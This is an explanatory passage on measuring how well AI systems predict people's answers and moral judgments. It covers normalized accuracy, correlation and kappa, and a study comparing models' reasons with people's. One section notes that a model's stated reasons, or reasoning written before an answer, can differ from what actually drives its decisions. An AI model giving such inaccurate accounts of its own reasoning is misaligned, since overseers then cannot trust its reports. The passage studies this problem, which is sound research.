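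Normalized accuracy can exceed 1, because a system can have the majority follower's advantage when predicting a single person too. If someone gives their usual answer to a two-option question 90% of the time, they agree with themselves 82% of the time, so a system that always predicts their usual answer has a normalized accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10. If people agree with themselves 79.5% of the time, the best possible accuracy is somewhere between 79.5% and 89%.

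Dividing accuracy by self-agreement can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a system predicts 60% of one group's answers correctly and 50% of another's, and people in the two groups repeat their own answers 80% and 65% of the time. Its normalized accuracy is then 0.75 for the first group and 0.77 for the second, so it appears to do slightly better on the second group, although it is wrong about that group more often. In the revision, Park and colleagues report accuracy alongside self-agreement, which avoids this problem.

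For answers on a numerical scale, researchers also need to report correlation, because predictions can have high accuracy without capturing any differences between people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports correlation in 19 preregistered studies of simulated people. The simulations come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset in which people's own answers had an average test-retest accuracy of 81.72%. The studies define accuracy as one minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale. In the revision by Park and colleagues, predicting the sample average for everyone gave an average error of 0.65 on personality scores from 1 to 5, which is an accuracy of 84% by that definition.

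As on BehaviorBench, good predictions of individuals didn't produce a realistic population. Given both interviews and survey answers, the simulation produced answers that varied less than people's, with a standard deviation only 87% as large. Across five experiments, the simulated effects were typically about five times as large as the real ones.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Majority accuracy, kappa, top-k match and distributional match all compare answers. If two systems give the same answers on every test case, they get the same scores, even if they rely on different considerations and would disagree on new cases.

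In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) therefore collected reasons as well as verdicts. They used 500 short moral scenarios, 100 in each of five areas. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, as did seven language models. In three of the areas, the people and the models also chose reasons from a fixed list. For everyday wrongdoing, they could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

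The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of scenarios. Their reasons matched people's less well. Where several principles could apply, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides selected by the number at least one side selected. If one side chose harm and respect and the other chose harm and promises, the overlap is one third.

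| | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing: overlap in principles | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses: overlap in principles | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Duties and excuses: same view of the excuse | 63.2% | 53.7% |
| Justice: same reason | 72.7% | 64.8% |

The differences are all in the same direction, but they are modest, and two people often gave different reasons too. The right-hand column also pools the leading models with four weaker ones. All five human judges had a broadly Central European background, so people elsewhere might choose other reasons.

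The clearest pattern was in the reasons people and models gave for rejecting excuses. In one scenario, a driver claims to be exempt from a road toll because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all such scenarios, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). Gemini matched the majority verdict almost as often as Claude did, but its mix of reasons was much further from people's.

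In this study, the leading models' verdicts matched the majority about as often as two people agreed with each other (88.1%), but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Measured against the majority, each person would score about 94%.

The leading models' kappas of 0.849 to 0.857 aren't comparable with the kappa of 0.755 between people either, because they imply a chance agreement of about 22%, compared with about 51% for people. The models' kappas probably come from pooling the labels from all five areas, which can inflate kappa.

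### Why stated reasons don't reveal a model's reasoning

Machidon and colleagues treat the models' reasons only as "expressed moral grounds". A model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that consideration affected its verdict. The answer format listed the verdict before the reasons, so a model that followed that order wrote its reasons after the verdict was fixed. Asking for the reasons first wouldn't solve the problem, because research cited by Weller and Barkett shows that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can also differ from what drives the answer.

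Weller and Barkett instead use a model's decisions to estimate how much weight it gives each fact about a case. They fit one regression to the model's decisions and another to those of the organization it should follow, then compare the two sets of weights. Their score is 1 if the relative weights are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to be opposed. On 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. Models with weights closer to the court's also matched its decisions more often.

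In the credit data, accuracy barely reflected how differently the models behaved. Five models rated between 5.5% and 68% of the same 600 applicants as good risks, but all were between 44% and 54% accurate. Half the applicants had good ratings, so a model that rejected everyone would have been 50% accurate.

The estimated weights can reveal that a lender's software marks down foreign workers, even if this isn't among the software's stated reasons. They don't show a model's internal reasoning, since different processes can produce the same pattern of decisions.
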